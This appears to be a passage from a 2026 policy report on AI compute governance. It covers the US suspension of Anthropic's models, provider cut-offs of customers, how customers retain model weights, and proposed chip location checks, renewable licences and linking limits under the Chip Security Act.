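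The order was a poor fit for its stated purpose. Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, points out that it restricted a French or British cyber defender but not an American criminal. He thinks the government restricted access by nationality because export law offered no other quick way to act. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, and seemed content when the order led to that result.

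The US company Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web (2026)). On 26 June the government let selected American organisations, over 100 according to Bove (2026), use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. It reported that the classifier worked in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. The suspension led to a new safeguard and more government oversight, though Anthropic disputed that the original flaw justified the suspension.

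### What a suspension needs in order to work

To cut off a customer immediately, a provider must control the machines the customer depends on. Microsoft ran the servers that held Nayara's email, so employees lost access at once. SAP could withhold only future updates to software on Nayara's own computers, which apparently began to affect invoicing two months later. Rented compute is like the Microsoft service because the provider runs the machines. Owning chips is more like having SAP's software installed, since the owner can keep using them but may eventually need repairs. A co-location customer owns its servers, so it can move them elsewhere if it loses its power supply.

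A government must also have legal power over the provider, and another government may have it too. SAP's German parent had to obey EU sanctions while its Indian subsidiary faced an Indian court. The subsidiary's support contract said that SAP was not liable if export laws prevented it from providing the service, but the court still ordered it to resume support. A compute provider could face the same conflict. If an American rule led Datasection to stop serving Tencent, the company holding the contract might ask a Japanese court to enforce it. If the court did so, Datasection would have to choose between losing its supply of new chips and disobeying a court order at home.

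The provider needs to know whom to cut off. This was easy with Nayara because the EU had published its name. It was harder with the Israeli unit because the decision depended on how the unit used the service, and Microsoft had promised not to look at the data. With Fable 5, the government chose a criterion on which Anthropic had collected no information, so the only safe response was to cut off everyone.

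A provider of large computing clusters can suspend selected customers more easily than Anthropic could. It may have a few dozen major customers, whereas Anthropic said it had deployed its model to hundreds of millions of people. The provider can establish where each customer is headquartered before signing a contract, and then suspend only the relevant accounts. But if a rule depends on whether a customer is working on weapons, the provider has the same difficulty as Microsoft.

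Finally, the customer must have no quick substitute. Nayara replaced its email within days but could not easily replace years of stored data or its accounting system. In Anthropic's tests, every other model it tried, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could produce the same attack demonstration that had alarmed the government. The order therefore did little to make that ability less available. But according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had stronger cyber abilities than any other model, so its users lost something they could not get elsewhere.

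How quickly a developer can replace lost compute depends mainly on how much it loses. A developer that loses 100 chips can probably rent another 100 within days, but one that loses 15,000 may have to wait months for a provider to build a new cluster, as the delays at Datasection's Sydney site suggest. If only one company enforces a restriction, its competitors can still take the customer. Microsoft's terms of service did not bind other cloud providers, whereas a government rule can cover every provider within that government's jurisdiction.

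### What the customer keeps

When a developer trains a model on rented chips, it can copy the finished weights like any other file, and a later suspension does not affect the copy. A model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data centre, copying it takes less than half an hour:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

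The customer then needs far fewer chips to use the model than it needed to train it. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H200s apiece have 2.3 terabytes in total, enough to hold the whole model. A company with millions of users would need to run many copies, but a government laboratory might need only one.

A cut-off during training also need not destroy weeks of work, because developers regularly save the state of an unfinished model in case hardware fails. The saved state includes extra numbers used in training and may be eight times the size of the weights, but copying it would still take less than four hours.

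Suppose a provider suspends a customer that has completed 80% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If the customer has kept a recent copy of the model elsewhere, it needs only another 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Several Chinese internet companies have each reportedly received about 10,000 H200s, and that many chips running at 40% of full speed could finish the run in about two months. A suspension in the first week of training would have denied the customer nearly all of the computation it had planned to rent, so officials gain much more by acting early.

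Customers who fear being cut off may make copies sooner. Nayara lost access to its own data, and any company that studies its case will probably keep a current backup outside its provider's control. An AI developer that expects a suspension has the same reason to copy its weights off the provider's servers every day.

Anthropic could withdraw its models more completely because its customers never had the weights. They kept only the answers they had already received and any software or documents they had made from them. Developers can use such answers to train a smaller model to imitate the larger one, a method called distillation. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories almost certainly used this method to catch up with American models. Fable 5 was designed to resist distillation, but closing an account cannot take back the answers a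 customer has already collected.

### The cost in customers' trust

Critics of suspension worry that customers will leave providers that might cut them off. Several politicians in Europe described the Anthropic order as proof of an American "kill switch". Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

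By June 2026, Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft, and the European Parliament had replaced Google Search with Qwant, a French search engine. These moves show growing demand for alternatives to American providers, but they are not clear evidence of a response to cut-offs. The European Parliament, for instance, said it switched because of the collection of personal data.

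Earlier suspensions had also made the risk more concrete. The French AI and Digital Council cites Adobe's withdrawal of services from Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and the case of a French judge at the International Criminal Court, whom the United States sanctioned in 2025 and who has lost access to American digital services. The Council thinks hosting computers in France would not prevent a cut-off if an American company still provided the service. A customer worried about this would want a provider outside US control as well as a data centre outside the United States.

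European governments and investors are trying to create such providers. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed measures intended to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and the order strengthened the political case for them. Days after the order, Nolan reported that the French AI developer Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion.

There is less evidence that customers have moved large AI workloads. The EU gets about 70% of its cloud computing from elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so European customers have few alternatives. Under the Commission's proposal, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. The Decoder reports that European experts disagree about whether to build competing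 AI systems or secure access to American ones through contracts and trade agreements.

A new European cloud company would also probably buy Nvidia chips, so its future deliveries would depend on American decisions. It could keep running the chips it had, which is an advantage over renting from an American company, but it could not expand freely. Customers outside Europe have another reason for caution, because it was EU sanctions that led to Nayara's cut-off. An Indian company that replaced Microsoft with a German provider might become more exposed to European sanctions.

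As Tan argues, Chinese companies would probably avoid foreign data centres after a single general cut-off. European customers have more reason to believe that the Anthropic order was an exception, but if the United States repeatedly cuts off allies, they may start to plan as Chinese companies do. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school quoted by Nolan, warned that unilateral control could increase American leverage for a while but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

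### Whether the threat deters misuse

Supporters of suspension can reply that the power to cut customers off is useful even when it isn't used. Customers that depend on a provider have a reason to follow its rules if they believe it will detect violations and act on them. A government can also use the threat of suspension to improve a provider's behaviour. Anthropic added its classifier and expanded its work with officials while its models were unavailable, and it had a strong commercial interest in avoiding another shutdown.

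Christakis adds that European critics would probably have wanted their own governments to act if they had received a credible warning about a dangerous model. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". They object more to how the government used this power in June 2026 than to its having the power.

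The threat of a cut-off is most likely to deter misuse when customers know what would trigger it and can avoid doing that. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance meets both conditions. The secret order to Anthropic did not, since a hospital in Britain lost access to Fable 5 because of something researchers at Amazon had found. The sanctions on Nayara partly met them, because the refiner could in principle have changed its owners or oil supplies, but not in the four days before Microsoft acted.

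BIS's November 2026 rule gives existing providers 90 days to respond. The rule depends on where customers are headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot keep its access simply by promising to do only civilian work. BIS could give customers an incentive to stick to civilian work through licence conditions that state which uses would end their access.

Such conditions would deter little if nobody checked compliance. Microsoft had prohibited mass surveillance before The Guardian's report, but the Israeli unit had reportedly used Azure for it anyway. A compute provider that bans military work but never examines what its customers run may also learn of a violation only when a journalist or an intelligence agency discovers it.

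## Proposals to locate or disable chips after sale

Some researchers and members of Congress want chips that are sold to include some of the controls that a rental provider has. A chip could prove roughly where it is, stop running unless its owner renews a licence, or be unable to join a large cluster. In December 2026 only the location check was close to commercial use, and Congress was preparing to vote on a bill that could make it compulsory for many exported chips.

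| | Location check | Renewable licence | Linking limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in December 2026 | Prototype for the H100; Nvidia is developing optional software | Design only | Design only, though Nvidia has sold chips with slower links |
| Precision | Shows the region, not the user or purpose | Can treat each owner differently | Restricts large training runs more than other work |
| Quantity | Helps to count the chips in a country | Can cap running time or total operations | Caps the chips in one cluster, not the number owned |
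| Suspension | None | When the current licence runs out | None |

### Turning delay into distance

A quick reply from a chip proves that the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers, which a location check could use.

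1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The owner can't prepare the answer in advance, because nobody knows the number beforehand.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.
4. It halves the time and multiplies by the speed of light to get the greatest possible distance.

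Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending a request. The signal spent at most 1 millisecond travelling each way, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the landmark and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

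| Round trip to Singapore | Greatest distance over fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only over a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. A chip in Shenzhen could take 30 milliseconds to answer, but so could a chip in Johor on a congested network. The time a chip needs to sign its answer also makes the estimate less precise. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the landmark's calculation doesn't allow for it, the radius of the circle grows by 750 kilometres.

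Several landmarks can narrow the area. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes drawing a circle around each landmark and rejecting any claimed location outside the overlap. If a landmark in Hong Kong received the same chip's reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 450 kilometres of there, and the owner's claim that it is in Johor would be false.

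This is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but locations on either side of a border are harder to tell apart. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so even a landmark right next to a data centre there would have to receive a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a move across the border.

### How close location checks are to use

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location check has worked on H100s, and that Nvidia is developing its own, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald think location checks could be in place in about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years.

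The cost would be small. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would cost under $1 million, and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is the price of 500 H200s at $25,000 each.

Owners could try to defeat a location check by slowing a chip's replies to hide where it is, or by using unusually fast connections to mislead a system that assumes ordinary internet delays. Fast connections cannot beat a limit based on the speed of light, but an attacker who took over a landmark or copied a chip's secret key could forge the result. Better physical protection for the key would help, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends.

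The check also works only once a chip has power and a network connection. It would have shown nothing about the sealed crates that US officials found at Megaspeed's Malaysian site, or about H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse. Officials would have to treat a long period without a response from a chip as a reason to inspect.

Even a perfect location check would not identify who is using a chip remotely. The chips INF Tech rented were in Jakarta, where the seller had sent them, so they would have passed every check. Location checks address diversion, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, but other rules would have to cover rentals.

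Location verification could still make sale controls more precise. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name, argues that without it BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which allow more smuggling. If BIS could confirm that chips stayed in Malaysia, it would have less reason to require a licence for a Malaysian bank's single server. The argument is sound about smuggling, but BIS would still have to worry about who might be given access to a larger Malaysian buyer's chips.

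### Licences that a chip must renew

Of these proposals, a renewable licence would make a sold chip most like a rented one. Researchers at RAND, including Lennart Heim, described a version called offline licensing in 2024. The chip would leave the factory with firmware that prevents it from running at full speed without a valid licence. Each licence would be a short file, signed by the issuer, that identifies one chip and sets an allowance of time or computation. The issuer could be the manufacturer or a government agency. The chip would check the signature, confirm that the file had not been used before, and count down the allowance as it ran. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner loaded another licence.

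The owner could load the licence file from a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection. The issuer could disable the chip by declining to issue the next licence, without sending a shutdown command.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a government could suspend access. If the issuer stopped renewing 90-day licences for a thousand H100s with evenly spread expiry dates, the average chip would run for another 45 days. At 40% of full speed, the chips would together perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. With seven-day licences, the total falls to 1.2 × 10²³. An ordinary buyer who runs the same chips for four years gets 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

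An allowance measured in operations would also add a cumulative-use limit to sale controls, which have never had one. A thousand H100s with a shared allowance of 10²⁴ operations would use it up in about 29 days. The owner could then ask for more and explain what the chips were doing, much as a cloud customer would under Heim and Egan's scheme.

Precision would improve less. The issuer could refuse one owner without affecting others, but it would know only who held the chips. If a Malaysian company with valid licences rented its chips to Alibaba, the chips would run as normal. The issuer would have to rely on the Malaysian company to identify its customers, as BIS does under the November 2026 rule.

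No major AI chip appears to ship with a licence of this kind. A partial precedent is Nvidia's commercial software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines, which restricts performance when it cannot find a valid licence. But that software only has to deter customers from skipping a payment, whereas a government's licence would have to withstand a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip and years to study it. Securing a chip against such an owner is much harder than protecting a machine in the provider's own building.

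Existing chips may not be secure enough to enforce a licence requirement, because an attacker could try to restore older firmware that predates it. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the protection is probably too weak and new chips could be needed.

No cost estimate for renewable licences is as specific as the one for location checks. Redesigning a chip would take years, and owners would bear the cost of mistakes. At the price Datasection appears to charge in Osaka, a one-day delay in renewing licences for 15,000 chips would leave about $1.1 million worth of computing unused.

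### Limits on linking chips together

A chip could restrict which other chips it works with instead of expiring. The RAND researchers called their version a "fixed set". The manufacturer would assign each chip to a group, and chips would identify themselves to each other before opening their fast links. A chip would exchange data quickly with members of its group and only slowly with everything else.

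Limiting how many chips can be connected by fast links targets the training of large models, which depends on those links. If the limit were 256 H100s, one group running at 40% of full speed would need 31 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company could still serve a finished model from many separate groups, and a hospital with one server would not be affected.

The limit would not cap how many chips a buyer owns, and it would become less restrictive as algorithms improved. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, by December 2026 a group of 256 H100s could train a model in under two months that matches a 10²⁶-operation model from 2023. Developers are also looking for ways to train across slow connections, which would let several groups share a training job. A government could set a smaller group size for future chips, but could not shrink the groups already sold unless those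 chips accepted new instructions.

Nvidia's A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, loosely resembled a group limit, but a buyer could connect any number of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A true group limit would be stricter because a buyer could not get around it by adding more chips, but it exists only as a design.

It would also complicate repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate a group of 256 would need roughly one new chip a year, which somebody would have to authorise to join the group. This would be a modest burden, but the replacement process would be an obvious target for a dishonest owner.

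*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a more general solution, a protected processor beside the AI chip that could enforce different rules over time. The processor could also measure its distance from a landmark and prove that it was in a permitted area without revealing where. That would address some privacy objections, but it requires new hardware that is much better protected.

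### The Chip Security Act

The American bill, the Chip Security Act, focuses on locating chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then attached it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

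The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week and that the bill would require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. Congress may therefore regulate sold and rented chips in the same law.

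*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out detailed wording for the defence bill in June, though negotiators could still change that wording. The amendment would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether smugglers have taken the chips to a destination of concern, such as China. The Commerce Department could choose among location checks, periodic inspections, written confirmations from trusted companies and other methods, and vary them by region and company.

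American companies can use written confirmations only if they keep secure control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. This would suit a cloud provider that rents out its own chips, but a company that sells servers to a stranger could not honestly promise to keep that control.

Many decisions would come after the bill became law.

| Deadline after enactment | Commerce Department's task | Date if enacted in December 2026 |
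|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report on suitable mechanisms and their costs | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Propose regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Require a mechanism on chips sent abroad | December 2027 |
| 2 years, then annually for 3 years | Study stronger mechanisms, including protection against tampering | December 2028 for the first study |
| Up to 2 years after a study | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses | December 2030 for the first study |

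*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the original bill set 180 days for the basic requirement instead of a year. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced. The Supermicro indictment supports that concern. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers with copied serial numbers to fool inspectors, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A location check would have exposed the replicas, because they could not sign a landmark's random number.

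Huizenga's June wording is looser than the committee's March version in two places. The March version told the department to require mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. In the June version, the requirement only had to be consistent with the department's own recommendations, and the reporting duty became optional. The department could also waive the requirements if foreign chips outside the rules became plentiful enough to put American companies at an undue disadvantage.

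The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more staff and $12 million through 2031. It expects supplying information to cost other companies less than $214 million a year. It does not count requirements attached to export licences as a new burden, so its figures don't show what the mechanisms would cost Nvidia or its licensed customers.

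### Backdoors and kill switches

China objected to these ideas before any chip used them. On 31 July 2025, soon after the United States signalled that it might allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk that the chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden way to get into or control a device. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained such a function, and Nvidia denied that it did.

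Five days later Nvidia published a broader rejection, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. Nvidia argued that any built-in switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. It accepted optional software that the owner controls, and in December 2025 it confirmed that it was building location software that customers could choose to install.

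Optional software helps an honest data centre prove that it still has its chips, but a smuggler will leave it off. BIS could require the software as a condition of a licence, so that a missing reply would be grounds for an investigation.

The Center for AI Safety replies that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but this overstates the effect of Huizenga's June wording. Under that wording, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches, functions that disable chips outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. The wording does not ban these measures, and it leaves the department's other powers intact. The advocates are right, however, that a location check does not require the ability to turn a chip off.

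The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location features could weaken the systems that contain them. This objection has some force, because any new code that answers messages from outside is a possible way in for attackers. The risk depends on how much the code can do. A function that only signs a number is easier to secure than one that accepts commands, and data centres already run management software with far wider powers.

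Industry statements about feasibility conflict. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said the company never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about his account. But Nvidia's own work on location software makes it hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible.

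China continued to object in July 2026, as the bills moved towards inclusion in the defence bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its security concerns may be sincere, since no government would want a rival to be able to switch off its data centres. But China also benefits from smuggled chips that a working location check would expose, and from any doubts about US chips that lead its companies to buy from Huawei.

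### Chips that are already installed

Manufacturers cannot add a new hardware feature to chips that have already left the factory, including the smuggled chips and the H20s and H200s that Nvidia has already delivered to China. Even if Congress passes the Chip Security Act in December 2026, manufacturers could sell chips without the required mechanism for up to another year.

Firmware updates can add a location check to some existing chips, as the H100 prototype suggests, but only if the operator cooperates. Datasection might install an update to keep buying from Nvidia, but the owner of smuggled servers in Inner Mongolia would not, and could keep running the old version.

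Huizenga's June wording covers some used chips because it applies to reexports and in-country transfers as well as first sales. A Malaysian company that bought H100s before the law existed would need an approved mechanism for them if it sold them to a neighbour, but not if it kept them and changed nothing.

For older chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that needs no new technology. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Staff would examine each chip and return it. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chips, and the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

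Checking a small random sample of chips can reveal a large diversion. Megaspeed imported 136,000 GPUs, about 50,000 more than Nvidia counted at its data centres. If those 50,000 were missing, the chance that ten chips picked at random would all be present is about 0.63¹⁰, or 1%. Detecting smaller losses takes a larger sample. If 5% of the chips were missing, BIS would have to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

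The gap left by older chips would shrink as owners replaced them. Two years after the new features became standard, a law-abiding company that doubled its purchases every year would have them in three-quarters of all the chips it had ever bought. Old chips would matter for longer in China, where buyers have fewer legal ways to replace them.

### If a disabling function is abused or attacked

Renewable licences would give the issuer power over every chip owner. Under the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, all users lost access the same day, including allies who had done nothing wrong. If every exported chip needed an American licence, a similar order could eventually stop data centres in Warsaw or Tokyo. Companies there might then prefer a slower chip that nobody else could disable. Rental customers already risk being cut off, but they can switch providers, whereas a buyer would be left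 with hardware it could not use.

Licences that expire are safer than a remote shutdown command, because a forged command could disable thousands of chips at once, while a refused renewal gives owners time to appeal or move their work. But an attacker could still disable chips without breaking into them, by stopping the issuer from renewing licences. Shorter licences let a government act faster but make such an outage more dangerous. A two-week outage would stop about a sixth of chips on 90-day licences, assuming that expiry dates were evenly spread, and every chip on a seven-day licence.

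Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and the control would fail. Splitting the key among several organisations would make it harder to steal and could also limit abuse. For example, the manufacturer, the United States and the importing country could each hold a part, and at least two of them would have to agree to stop a renewal. If their licences lapsed, chips could slow to a tenth of their normal speed instead of switching off, so that a hospital could keep its most important systems running.

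Each safeguard would weaken the control. A country that could block a suspension might protect a company the United States wanted to stop, and a chip slowed to a tenth of its speed would still be useful to a military laboratory.
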